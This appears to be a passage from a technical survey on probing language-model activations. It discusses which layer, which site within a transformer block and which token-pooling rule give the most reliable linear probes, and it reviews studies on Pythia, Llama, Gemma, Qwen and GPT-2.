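Linear probes for the lemma had an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers and were less accurate in later ones. The drop was small in some models, but accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa-v3-Large (418 million parameters) and from 0.95 to 0.25 in the models tested on Turkish. Accuracy for inflection stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer in most models and languages, and between 0.85 and 0.92 in Turkish.

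Both curves start high because the word largely determines both properties. They diverge in later layers, so a layer sweep for one property would be a poor way to choose a layer for the other. Early layers are better for identifying which word a token came from, while almost any layer works for tense or number.

The lemma probes could have succeeded by memorising individual words. They had thousands of classes to choose from, and when Li and Subramani ran control tasks with random labels, selectivity was close to zero for the lemma, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection in most languages. The falling curve may therefore reflect how easily a probe can recognise a word at each depth. That is useful to know, but we can learn little from it about a general notion of "lemma".

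The other concerns their conclusion that word identity becomes nonlinear in later layers. They base it on small neural networks, whose accuracy on lemmas fell less with depth than that of linear probes. But the paper reports in one passage that the networks improved lemma prediction in every language, and in another that linear probes beat them by 0.2 to 0.5 in every language. The networks also had only 64 hidden units for thousands of lemmas, which would handicap them at any layer. There is good evidence that word identity becomes harder to read linearly in later layers, but not that it takes a nonlinear form.

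### A rise to the last layers in GPT-2

Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, found that probe accuracy was highest in the late layers rather than the middle ones. They wrote artificial prompts of three types (sentiment, addition and factual questions) and trained a logistic regression at each layer to tell the types apart. They averaged the activations over all tokens and each accuracy over ten random splits into training and test data. Accuracy rose steadily with depth in the 12-layer GPT-2. In the 24-layer GPT-2 medium, it rose sharply in the second half and approached 90% in the final layers.

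They describe distilgpt2, a smaller copy of GPT-2, as the exception, with a peak "in the middle layers", around layers 5 and 6. But distilgpt2 has only six layers, so its peak is at the end, as in the other two models.

The evidence is thin, however. For GPT-2 medium, the main text gives a final-layer accuracy of 73%, while the appendix shows accuracy peaking near 90% in the final layers, and the paper does not explain the difference. It also does not state the number of prompts, and if there were few, repeating the split ten times would not make up for that. The main text also reports oddly low final-layer accuracies of 67% for distilgpt2 and 60% for GPT-2, where guessing would give 33%. Addition problems contain numbers and film reviews mostly do not, so a simple classifier based on word counts would probably do better. If so, the layer-0 score should be high, and a low score at an early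 layer would suggest a problem with fitting the probe.

Li and Subramani's measurements suggest a possible cause. In the middle layer of GPT-2 small, a single principal component (the direction along which the activations vary most) accounts for at least 90% of the variance. That much variation in one direction could make it hard for a lightly trained probe on raw activations to detect a small difference between prompt types. Standardising each coordinate would reduce the problem if a few coordinates carry most of that variance. Repeating the sweep with standardised activations and a word-count baseline would show how much of the rise remains.

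Differences in depth can explain at most the distilgpt2 result. That model has six layers, so only the fourth falls within the 64% to 80% range found in Qwen2.5, and a peak there would be hard to tell from one at layer 5. Neither depth nor training objective can explain the GPT-2 medium result, since GPT-2 medium has as many layers as Pythia-410M and both learned to predict the next token. Pooling mainly changes the early layers' scores, which averaging over all tokens should raise for an easy property like prompt type. The remaining explanations are the property itself and the possible faults in fitting.

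### Specialisation in predicting the next token

The usual explanation for a middle peak is that the last layers specialise in predicting the next token, and the architecture gives a reason to expect this. In a middle layer, a token's vector contributes to the prediction of the next token, and attention in later layers can also carry its contents to the tokens that follow. After the last block there is no more attention, so the vector at position t affects only the prediction for position t + 1, and training does not favour keeping information there that this prediction does not need.

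Next-token training gives the model no direct reason to keep a property that doesn't help with prediction, but no direct reason to remove it either. A probe's score falls only when other information overwrites the property or drowns it out. Properties that help predict the next token should therefore remain readable through the last layer, while others may fade.

Seen this way, the GPT-2 results are less of an exception. The type of a prompt is a strong clue to what comes next, such as a number after an addition problem. Inflection, which too stays readable, also affects the following words, for instance through agreement. The identity of the current word matters less once the model has predicted the next one. Whether a finished statement is true may matter little for predicting the token after it, which fits the decline in Qwen2.5. This is an interpretation after the fact, though, and none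 of the four experiments measured how much each property helped the model's predictions.

Skean and colleagues compared training objectives by probing five image models on object recognition. In ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE, which do not predict an image piece by piece, accuracy increased up to the final layers. AIM, which predicts each patch of an image from the ones before it, had its best accuracy in the intermediate layers, like a language model. This supports the explanation, but the evidence is limited because AIM was the only model of its kind tested. LLM2Vec is harder to explain. Its makers had enabled attention in both directions and trained it further on embedding tasks, but a layer before the last still did best on every task, with a smaller average gain of 2.1 points. It may have inherited the pattern from Llama 3, which was originally trained to predict the next token.

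A more direct test is to probe for a property that determines the model's next step. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) probes for whether a request requires an external tool, such as a search engine. In Qwen3-1.7B, a probe on the last of the 28 layers had an AUROC of 0.863 and one on the middle layer had 0.835, as the explanation would predict. Of the five larger models, only Qwen3-14B also had a higher AUROC at the last layer. In the other four, the AUROC was 0.004 to 0.023 higher at the middle layer. The paper compares only two individual layers per model, so it could have missed a peak at, say, 70% of the depth.

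Specialisation is a reasonable explanation for why the last layer often performs worse than earlier layers, but it does not predict which layer will be best for a new property. Finding that layer still requires a sweep across layers, including the last.

### Faults of the last layer in the smallest models

In very small models, probes on the last layer can fail. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained a probe on Pythia-70M, which has six layers, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. They averaged the residual stream over all tokens at the end of the fifth layer, and a probe trained on these averages classified 93% of biographies correctly on data balanced for gender. They write in a footnote that they could not get a logistic regression above chance at the sixth layer, "for unclear reasons". This is not fully consistent with the accompanying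 text, where they describe final-layer performance as only slightly worse.

The probe's poor result at the last layer more likely comes from the fitting method, since a single block is unlikely to have erased the difference between nursing and academic work. The researchers trained their probe for one pass through the data at a fixed learning rate, and they don't mention standardisation. That worked at the fifth layer, but the last layer of a small Pythia model has an unusual geometry.

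Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, measured the average cosine similarity between activations at each layer. In Pythia models of up to 160 million parameters, the last-layer vectors all point in nearly the same direction, a condition called anisotropy. In the larger Pythia models they do not. A simple calculation shows why this could upset a probe. Suppose every activation is the sum of a shared vector of length c and an individual part of length s, and that these parts are at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity between any two activations is then

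c² / (c² + s²)

If it is 0.9, c must be three times s. The shared vector carries no information about the label, yet it makes up most of every activation and dominates the first steps of training. The information is still in the individual parts, and subtracting the mean activation removes the shared vector. Nobody has shown that this caused the failure in Pythia-70M. It would be easy to test this by centring and standardising the last layer's activations, fitting the regression until it converges, and checking whether the score is still at chance.

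Godey and colleagues were studying a wider problem they call saturation, in which the performance of small Pythia models gets worse late in training. The loss on the training corpus rose in models of up to 410 million parameters. Pythia-160M's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at its final one. Last-layer anisotropy increased abruptly at about the same point in training.

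Godey and colleagues attribute saturation to the softmax bottleneck. The model computes its scores for the next token as W·h, where h is the last-layer activation, with d coordinates, and W is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. A table of these scores for many contexts has rank at most d, however many tokens and contexts it covers. Pythia-70M has d = 512 and a vocabulary of about 50,000. If the correct probabilities vary in more independent ways than d allows, the model has to approximate them. To find out when this matters, Godey and colleagues trained output matrices of restricted rank on activations from larger models. Predictions became noticeably worse below a rank of about 1,000, whatever the size of the model.

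*Tending Towards Stability* (2024) reports that the layers of smaller models, unlike those of larger ones, reach a final state only towards the end of training. It also reports that the effective rank of the smaller models' later layers, roughly the number of directions in use, tends to keep falling.

Researchers disagree about how the softmax bottleneck does harm. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, argue that the output layer harms training because 95 to 99% of the learning signal is lost on its way back through the output matrix W. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, tested this by reducing the rank of the signal sent back into the model while leaving the predictions and the updates to W unchanged. Restricting W to the same rank increased the loss substantially more than reducing the rank of the signal did. Murugan concludes that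 the experiments do not show that the natural loss of signal is harmful, which leaves the original bottleneck in the predictions as a possible cause.

A poor last-layer score in a Pythia model of 160 million parameters or fewer may come from the geometry of that layer, and is weak evidence about where other models represent the property. Pythia's developers released checkpoints from throughout its training, so an experimenter can repeat the sweep before and after saturation. Most of the newer small models, including Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, have hidden states with more than 1,000 coordinates. SmolLM2-360M has 960, just below the threshold, but that alone is no reason to expect the same problem.

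### Using all layers at once

A probe can take every layer as input, which avoids having to choose one. In the tool-use experiment, joining the vectors from layer 0 and all 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B raised the AUROC to 0.894, from 0.863 with the last layer alone. But the joined vector has 59,392 coordinates, and the probe needs enough labeled examples to learn a weight for each.

On their truth task, Wu and Wei compared a last-token probe that uses one layer with a probe that reads all layers and scores every token. In the four smallest Qwen2.5 models, the single-layer probe did better until the training set reached about 32,000 labels. With a million labels, the all-layer probe led by 0.08 AUROC in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, though some of that lead may come from the additional tokens. Training sets more often have a few hundred or a few thousand labels, and at that size choosing one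 layer is the better option.

### A procedure for choosing one layer

The search can begin with a coarse sweep at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the depth, which in Llama 3.2 1B means layers 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16. Layer 0 also serves as a baseline, and a sudden drop at layer 16 can reveal a problem with the last layer. A finer sweep then covers every layer between the coarse layers on either side of the best one. If layer 12 scores best, the finer sweep covers layers 9 to 15.

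If the true curve has a single peak and noise has not changed the order of the coarse scores, the peak must lie in this range. The method would have found all the peaks in the Qwen2.5 table. In the 0.5B model, for example, the coarse sweep covers layers 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24, and the fine sweep includes layer 16 whether layer 12 or layer 18 scores higher. The method could miss the higher peak if the curve has two, so when activations are already cached and the probes are linear, sweeping all 17 layers is simpler and takes little more compute. The coarse sweep saves more compute in deep models, or when each probe takes a lot of compute to train.

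The last step is to take the earliest layer whose score is within one standard error of the best. Suppose a fine sweep gives these results on 400 validation examples, with no later layer doing better:

| Layer | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 316 | 0.790 |
| 9 | 328 | 0.820 |
| 10 | 338 | 0.845 |
| 11 | 342 | 0.855 |
| 12 | 344 | 0.860 |

The standard error of the best accuracy is

√(0.86 × 0.14 / 400) = 0.017

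so the cut-off is 0.843, and the rule selects layer 10. If the model runs only to supply the probe, it can stop there and skip the remaining six blocks.

This version of the rule ignores the fact that both probes saw the same examples. A paired comparison is more exact. Let b be the number of examples that only the best layer's probe gets right, c the number that only the earlier layer's probe gets right, and n the total. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

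√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If b = 16 and c = 10 for layers 12 and 10, the difference is 0.015, slightly more than its standard error of 0.013, so the rule rejects layer 10. If b = 9 and c = 7 for layers 12 and 11, the difference is 0.005, less than its standard error of 0.010, so the rule selects layer 11. Both formulas assume independent examples. When several examples come from one source item, the experimenter should estimate the standard error by resampling whole items.

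The rule favours earlier layers more strongly when data are scarce. With 50 validation examples and the same accuracies, the unpaired standard error would be 0.049, and layer 9 would qualify. This is acceptable for a detector, but it makes the selected layer poor evidence of where the model computes something.

Exact layer numbers can change with the preprocessing and the data. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens trained probes for 16 task categories on 215 prompts and four instruction-tuned models, including Mistral-7B. The fine-grained ordering from standardised activations had a rank correlation of only 0.287 with the ordering from raw activations, and 0.101 with the ordering from activations scaled to equal length. Bouwens therefore reports only early, middle and late phases. An experimenter with a similarly small dataset can repeat the selection on resampled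 data and report the range of layers selected. Even a layer that is selected consistently may not be the best one for text unlike the validation set.

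## Choosing the site within a layer

A transformer block computes several vectors for every token, so researchers who have chosen a layer still have to choose which vector to probe. Most of the layer sweeps described so far used the residual stream at the end of each block. Probing another site in the same block can give higher accuracy, although part of the difference may come from how researchers fit the probes.

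### The vectors inside one block

The table below shows how one block of Llama 3.2 1B processes one token. As before, x is the token's vector as it enters the block, and N₁ and N₂ are the normalisation steps. W₁, W₂ and W₃ are weight matrices, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

| Site | Formula | Width | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First normalisation (LN1) | n₁ = N₁(x) | 2,048 | The incoming residual stream, rescaled |
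| Attention output | a = Attention(n₁) | 2,048 | Information gathered from this token and earlier ones |
| Residual stream after attention | x′ = x + a | 2,048 | The incoming stream plus the attention output |
| Second normalisation (LN2) | n₂ = N₂(x′) | 2,048 | The vector x′, rescaled |
| Feedforward projection | u = W₁n₂ | 8,192 | Weighted sums of the coordinates of n₂ |
| Feedforward activation | z = σ(u) ⊙ W₃n₂ | 8,192 | Nonlinear combinations of those coordinates |
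| Feedforward output | f = W₂z | 2,048 | What the feedforward network adds to the stream |
| Residual stream | x″ = x′ + f | 2,048 | The sum of everything so far |

In Gemma 3 1B, the residual stream has 1,152 dimensions and the feedforward activation has 6,912, so a probe on the feedforward activation needs six times as many weights.

The attention and feedforward outputs contain only what the current block adds to the residual stream. A property that an earlier block wrote there may be missing from both outputs, yet easy to read from x″. The two outputs help identify which module writes a property, but they are a risky default for a detector.

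The normalisation sites hold nearly the same information as the residual stream. In Llama, each coordinate j of a normalised vector is

N(x)ⱼ = gⱼ xⱼ / √(mean of the squared coordinates of x)

where the gains gⱼ are fixed after training. (The model also adds a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.) LN2 is therefore x′ with its overall length removed and its coordinates reweighted.

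The feedforward projection u adds nothing that a linear probe could use. For any probe weights w,

w·u = w·(W₁n₂) = (W₁ᵀw)·n₂

so every linear probe on u has an exact counterpart on LN2. The feedforward activation is different, because its nonlinearity can make a property linearly readable that was not so before.

The Hugging Face library's list of activations contains only the residual stream, so reading any other site requires a hook, a function that copies a module's input or output during the forward pass. The same module name can refer to different sites in different models. In the library's Llama code, `post_attention_layernorm` is LN2. In Gemma 3, which also normalises the outputs of attention and the feedforward network, that name refers to the normalised attention output, and LN2 is called `pre_feedforward_layernorm`. In Pythia models, attention and the feedforward network run in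 parallel on the same input, so LN2 does not include the current block's attention output.

### The second normalisation at 60% of the depth

Odonnat and colleagues compared all eight sites at every layer of nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Their 24 classification tasks cover 31 languages and include news topics, sentiment and sarcasm. They trained each probe on 8 to 16 examples per label and repeated each measurement ten times with new samples.

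LN2 was the best site in eight of the nine models. It worked best at about 70% of the depth in the Qwen3 models and near 50% in the others, so Odonnat and colleagues proposed always probing LN2 at 60% of the depth. They count blocks from zero and round down, which gives the 10th block in Llama 3.2 1B, the 16th in Gemma 3 1B and the 17th in Qwen3 1.7B.

Compared with the residual stream at the last layer, the rule raised accuracy by 2.44 percentage points on average. That is 86% of the gain from the best combination of layer and site in each model. Picking the best layer of the residual stream recovered only 39%, even though that choice used the test scores. The results for the three smallest models are as follows, with gains in percentage points:

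| Model | Accuracy, residual stream, last layer | Gain, residual stream at 60% | Gain, LN2 at 60% | Gain, best layer and site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5% | +0.6 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.6% | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1% | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.6 |

In these models, moving the probe to 60% of the depth does not improve results on average if it stays in the residual stream. Results improve only when the site changes too.

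The gain varies a lot between tasks. Averaged over the nine models, it was 10.9 points on a set of Polish reviews and 8.9 on Bulgarian shop reviews, but the median over the 24 tasks was 1.7. Most of the gain on the two review tasks came from the depth, since the residual stream at 60% of the depth gained 8.9 and 6.1 points on them. The effect of the site is smaller but more consistent. At that depth, LN2 beat the residual stream on 22 of the 24 tasks, tied on one and lost by 0.1 points on the other.

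However, the rule lowered average accuracy on three tasks, including Korean sarcasm and tweet topics. On tweet topics, Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy fell from 66.6% with the last-layer residual stream to 57.7% with the rule. Experimenters with enough validation data should therefore still compare layers.

### Site or scale

Odonnat and colleagues chose both the site and the depth after seeing the test scores on the same tasks they used to evaluate the rule. This probably inflates the 2.44-point gain only slightly, because a single rule had to work across 216 pairs of model and task, and it improved 78% of them. The choice of site also looks stable, since the results from any one of the three model families would have led to LN2. The choice of depth is less certain, because the results from Qwen3 alone would have led to 70%, and those from the other two families to about 50%. Nobody has yet tested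 the rule on a model family or a set of tasks that wasn't used to choose it.

The fitting procedure raises a more serious doubt. Odonnat and colleagues standardised every coordinate before fitting probes on vision models, but they don't mention doing so for the language models. There they followed the benchmark's protocol, which uses the same penalty strength everywhere and stops after at most 100 iterations. Activations at LN2 have a similar scale in every text, while the scale of the residual stream varies. A fixed penalty could therefore suit LN2 better than the residual stream, especially with so few training examples.

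Some of the results for Llama 3.2 1B suggest that this happened. On a news task in Siswati, a language of southern Africa, the last-layer residual stream gave 70.8% accuracy. At 60% of the depth, the residual stream gave 51.6% and LN2 in the same block gave 74.4%. LN2 rescales x′, which differs from x″ only by the feedforward output. Adding that one vector seems unlikely to hide the topic of a news article, so a poor fit is a more likely cause. An Italian legal task shows a similar drop, from 56.5% to 42.0%, with LN2 at 53.3%. Without these two tasks, moving from the last layer to 60% of the depth in the model's residual stream would have gained about 0.4 points instead of losing 1.1.

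LN2 was the best site in every model except Gemma 3 4B, where the feedforward projection u was best. Anything a linear probe can read from u, it can also read from LN2, so u's advantage must have come from the fitting procedure or from chance.

The best site was different in the vision experiments, which used standardised features. Across 15 image models, the feedforward activation was part of the best combination in 64.8% of cases and LN2 in only 9.3%. The activation's extra width does not explain its success, because the equally wide projection u did worse than the residual stream at the last layer. The contrast with language models fits the idea that LN2 benefits from its scale. But image models differ from language models in many other ways, and most of the image datasets had thousands of training examples.

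LN2 may also have a real advantage when a probe uses the average of all tokens, as these did. Suppose a text has ten tokens, nine with residual-stream vectors of length 10 and one with a vector of length 300. The long vector then supplies 300/390, or 77%, of the total length that goes into the average. Normalising each vector first reduces the long vector's share to about a tenth. Standardising the coordinates after averaging cannot undo the imbalance, because the tokens are already mixed. A probe on the last token alone does not average tokens, so it may gain less from LN2.

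An experimenter could separate these explanations by standardising the coordinates at x′, LN2 and x″, tuning the penalty at each site, and comparing the probes again. If the LN2 probe still does best, the next step is to normalise each token's residual-stream vector before averaging. If the residual-stream probes then do as well, LN2's advantage comes from normalisation rather than its position in the block.

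Until someone runs this test, LN2 is worth adding to a layer sweep alongside the residual stream, with both standardised. When there are too few labels for a sweep, LN2 at 60% is a reasonable default for probes that average over tokens.

### Sparse autoencoder latents

A probe can also take sparse autoencoder latents as input. These are the learned features into which Tiwari and colleagues split their truth probe. The autoencoder is a second network that turns each activation into a much longer vector of latents and learns to reconstruct the activation from it. People can often describe what activates a latent. If each latent represented one concept, a probe on a few of them might need fewer examples and work better on new data.

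Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes on sparse autoencoder latents using 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. They took the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the best layer for ordinary probes, and encoded it with sparse autoencoders that had about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them.

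One study tested whether adding sparse autoencoder probes to a set of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, improved results. For each dataset, it chose the method with the best validation score, once from the ordinary methods alone and once from the larger set. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, it chose a sparse autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC was slightly lower than with the ordinary methods alone. Adding the probes did not help on average with scarce or unbalanced data either. Validation scores are unreliable when training labels are wrong, so for that case the study compared the probes directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage. These results also held in Llama-3.1-8B.

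To test the probes on unfamiliar data, Kantamneni and colleagues used eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples:

- two harder versions of language-understanding tasks, one of them on grammaticality;
- three tasks on detecting a phrase, such as "living room", with the texts translated into another language;
- three tasks about historical figures, with altered names or with cartoon characters in their place.

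Each had 300 test examples. Ordinary logistic regression held up better overall than a probe on the latents.

In the "living room" task, one latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on the English texts but only 0.64 on the French ones. An automatic description linked this latent to living rooms and parlours. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French. The description was reasonable for English text but did not include the latent's dependence on language.

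Selecting latents by their descriptions helped only a little. The researchers asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance for each of three tasks, placing last any that looked like accidents of the training data. Dropping the low-ranked latents raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks but did not help on the third. On the "living room" task, the latent ranked last, supposedly about laboratory equipment, had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French texts.

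An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found a small advantage for sparse autoencoder probes, which Kantamneni and colleagues suggest may have come from a weak baseline. For both kinds of probe, the earlier study took the maximum of each coordinate over all tokens, which suits latents but works poorly on raw activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran their test on 60 datasets, latents pooled this way beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time. The share fell to 8.7% after they added an ordinary probe with learned token weights to the comparison.

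Both main models here have well over 3 billion parameters. The closest evidence for small models is a comparison of eight sparse autoencoder designs on Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better as inputs to probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) report more mixed results. They probed one of the larger Gemma 2 models for answerability, meaning whether a question can be answered from the text provided. They trained on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. At layer 31, the best single sparse autoencoder latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on other SQuAD questions, and ordinary linear probes reached about 0.9.

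Neither ordinary probes nor single latents were reliable on new datasets. Both did well on equations, where the unanswerable cases contained undefined variables. Ordinary probes did badly on questions about celebrities, while a few latents did fairly well. The latents did badly on yes-or-no questions. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a probe uses the whole activation and a single latent does not. But adding more latents improved accuracy only on SQuAD, and on the new datasets the combinations did no better than the best single latent.

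Heindrich and colleagues also found latents at layer 20 that worked well on the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but a search on SQuAD had selected different ones. Someone with labels from the new domain could find such a latent, but could also use those labels to train an ordinary probe.

Ordinary activations are the better starting point for a detector, but latents are more useful for finding out what a probe has learned from a dataset. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a successful latent was active mainly on punctuation. The AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a last-token probe could separate them without using their content. The researchers also discovered this with an ordinary probe, by running it over unrelated text and looking at the highest-scoring tokens.

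### Combining several layers

The tool-use experiment joined the vectors of all layers, but there are other ways to combine them. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) compared three methods that use all tokens and layers of Llama 3.2 3B, counting the input embedding as a layer. Each method reduces the tokens at every layer to one vector, then reduces those 29 vectors to one and applies a linear classifier.

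The simplest method takes the mean or the maximum in both steps. The scoring gate learns which tokens and layers to weight more heavily. It gives each vector hᵢ a score and computes

sᵢ = tanh(w·hᵢ)

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

v = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

with a separate w for the tokens of each layer and one more for combining the layers. That makes 30 vectors of 3,072 numbers, or 92,160 parameters before the final classifier. The third method uses small attention modules in place of the gates and needs about 35 million parameters. A linear probe on one layer of the same model has 3,073.

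Meyoyan and Del Corro tested these probes on ToxicChat, a dataset of toxic and harmless requests to chatbots. They trained them either on ToxicChat itself or on WildGuardMix, a broader collection of harmful and harmless prompts. The scores are F1, which combines the share of toxic requests that a probe finds with the share of its alarms that are correct:

| Method | Parameters | F1, trained on ToxicChat | F1, trained on WildGuardMix |
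|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or maximum | 0.003 million | 73.5 | 53.3 |
| Scoring gate | 0.10 million | 80.5 | 64.8 |
| Attention modules | 35 million | 84.5 | 72.9 |

The largest probe scored highest in both columns, and its score dropped least when the training data came from elsewhere, so having more parameters did not make it more sensitive to that change here. Meyoyan and Del Corro report similar results for two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

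These figures do not show that the improvement came from combining layers, because the same methods also learn how to weight the tokens, and the toxicity comparison has no probe on a single well-chosen layer. The sentiment comparison comes closer because it includes cited results for SentriLlama, which cuts the same Llama model off at a selected layer and trains a classifier there. SentriLlama classified 95.8% of film reviews correctly on one dataset and 95.9% on another, against 95.2% and 95.4% for the 35-million-parameter probe. On a task with several emotions, SentriLlama scored 82.2% and the 35-million-parameter probe scored 87.7%. One good layer seems to be enough for simple sentiment, while harder distinctions may benefit from more layers, more tokens or a nonlinear probe.

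The large probes were also less stable on SST-2, the second film-review dataset. Probes with 35 million parameters had an accuracy of 95.4%, which varied little over three runs. Probes with 283 million parameters averaged 89.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. The AUROC was about 0.99 for both sizes, so the larger probes still ranked the reviews well, and their errors came mostly from a badly placed threshold. Checking the threshold on validation data would catch this.

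All of these experiments used at least 7,000 examples, and Meyoyan and Del Corro don't establish how few would be enough. They also tried about 100 settings per dataset, and comparing that many reliably requires a large validation set. With 500 labelled texts, the 35-million-parameter probe would have 70,000 parameters for every example. Wu and Wei's experiments with factual statements are another reason for caution, because single-layer probes did better up to about 32,000 labels.

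Probing a weighted average of layers adds few parameters. The method learns one weight per layer and applies a single linear probe to the weighted sum. It was popularised by ELMo, the early language model used in the control-task experiments. In Llama 3.2 1B, it adds 17 parameters to the probe's 2,049. The layers should be on a common scale first, or those with the longest vectors will dominate the sum.

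A probe that uses the last layer also can't save computation by stopping the model early. If the model is generating a reply anyway, the probe adds only its own computation. In Meyoyan and Del Corro's timing test, the scoring gate raised the time per prompt from 26 to 31 milliseconds, and the attention modules raised it to 40.

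## Choosing the tokens

A probe that classifies a whole text has to turn the vectors of all the text's tokens into a single score. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector for "not" in "The film was not good" would be the same if the next word were "bad". Only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text, so it is the obvious one to probe.

However, the model also uses that vector to predict the next token. If a text ends in a full stop, the last vector has to help predict how the next sentence begins, which may depend only a little on the text's topic. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) reports that ordinary activations predict the next token 15 to 20 percentage points more accurately than vectors built from values inside the attention modules, but represent the meaning of sentences less well.

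### Four pooling rules

Let h₁ to h_T be the activations of a text's T tokens. The common rules for pooling them into one vector v are:

- last token: v = h_T
- mean: v = (1/T) Σₜ hₜ
- maximum: vⱼ = maxₜ hₜⱼ, taken separately for each coordinate j
- attention: v = Σₜ αₜhₜ, where αₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

In attention pooling, the experimenter fits q, a vector of weights, together with the probe. Meyoyan and Del Corro's scoring gate works the same way, except that its tanh keeps any token's weight within a factor of e² (about 7.4) of any other's, so the result stays closer to a plain mean.

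A probe can also score every token first and pool the scores. For a linear score and the mean, the order makes no difference:

(1/T) Σₜ (w·hₜ + b) = w·[(1/T) Σₜ hₜ] + b

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages token scores for its mean probes, and these scores also give a heat map of the tokens that raised the result. Averaging token scores gives a different result from scoring the averaged activations if the probe applies the sigmoid to each token before averaging. Training can also differ, because fitting a probe to single tokens, each with its text's label, generally gives different weights from fitting it to averages.

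Scoring each token and then taking the maximum can give a different result from taking the maximum of the activations first, even when the score is linear. For example, if two tokens have activations (2, 0) and (0, 2) and the probe has weights (1, −1), the token scores are 2 and −2, so the maximum score is 2. Taking the maximum of each coordinate first gives the vector (2, 2), which matches neither token's activations and scores 0.

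The last, mean and maximum vectors are easy to cache. Attention pooling and the maximum of token scores require caching every token's vector, because their results depend on weights the experimenter has not yet fitted.

### One strong token in a long text

Suppose that one token in a text of T tokens scores 10 and the others score 0. For attention pooling, suppose also that q·h is 5 higher for that token than for each of the others, which gives it a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + T − 1).

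| Pooling rule | Score, 10 tokens | Score, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Attention | 9.4 | 1.3 |
| Maximum of token scores | 10 | 10 |

In the longer text, the strong token's share of the mean is a hundred times smaller. Its share of the weight in attention pooling falls less, but it still drops from 94% to 13% because every extra token adds to the denominator.

The maximum isn't diluted in a longer text, but it has more chances of a false alarm. Suppose neutral tokens' scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 3.1, each neutral token has about a 0.1% chance of setting off the detector. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or 1%, in a harmless text of ten tokens, and 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, in one of 1,000. Raising the threshold to about 4.3 brings the chance for the longer text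 back to 1%, and the strong token's score is still well above the threshold.

Changing the threshold would not make the mean reliable for the 1,000-token text. Averaging reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.032, but the strong token raises the average by only 0.01, or about a third of a standard deviation. In the ten-token text, it raises the average by about three standard deviations.

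### Tests on small models

In *Pool Me Wisely*, Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the pooled output of several models, including GPT-2. The tasks below are sorting bank customers' requests, classifying tweets, and predicting the next token of simple stories. A next-token prediction counts as correct if the right token is among the top ten.

| Pooling rule, GPT-2 | Bank requests | Tweets | Next token |
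|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 45.5% | 63.9% | 84.6% |
| Mean | 86.5% | 68.6% | 38.8% |
| Maximum | 83.0% | 61.3% | 36.0% |
| Attention | 87.0% | 70.8% | 53.3% |

The last token is by far the best at predicting the next token and the worst at sorting the requests, which fits its double role. The gap on bank requests may be smaller at other layers, because Ennadir and colleagues pooled the model's final output, where the last token's vector is probably most specialised in prediction.

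Attention pooling worked best on both classification tasks in GPT-2 but was unreliable in larger models. With Llama 3 8B, it classified 51% of the bank requests correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points between runs, while mean pooling classified 88% correctly.

Shabalin and Belrose of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested attention probes on Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B in 2025. Their probe has several heads, each with its own query vector q, probe weights w and position weight m:

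aₜ = q·hₜ + m·t

score = Σ over heads of Σₜ softmax(a)ₜ (w·hₜ)

The position weight lets a head attend more to the start or the end of a text. For Llama 3.2 1B, an eight-head probe for a yes-or-no property would have 32,776 parameters, 16 times as many as a linear probe.

On the first of two collections of datasets, which includes bank requests, news topics, biographies and source code, mean probes generally beat last-token probes, and eight-head attention probes mostly beat both. On the second, taken from earlier work on finding individual neurons, last-token probes generally beat mean probes. Attention probes were noisy there and not clearly better than last-token probes. Since a large position weight would let an attention probe imitate a last-token probe, the cause is more likely a fitting problem than a lack of capacity.

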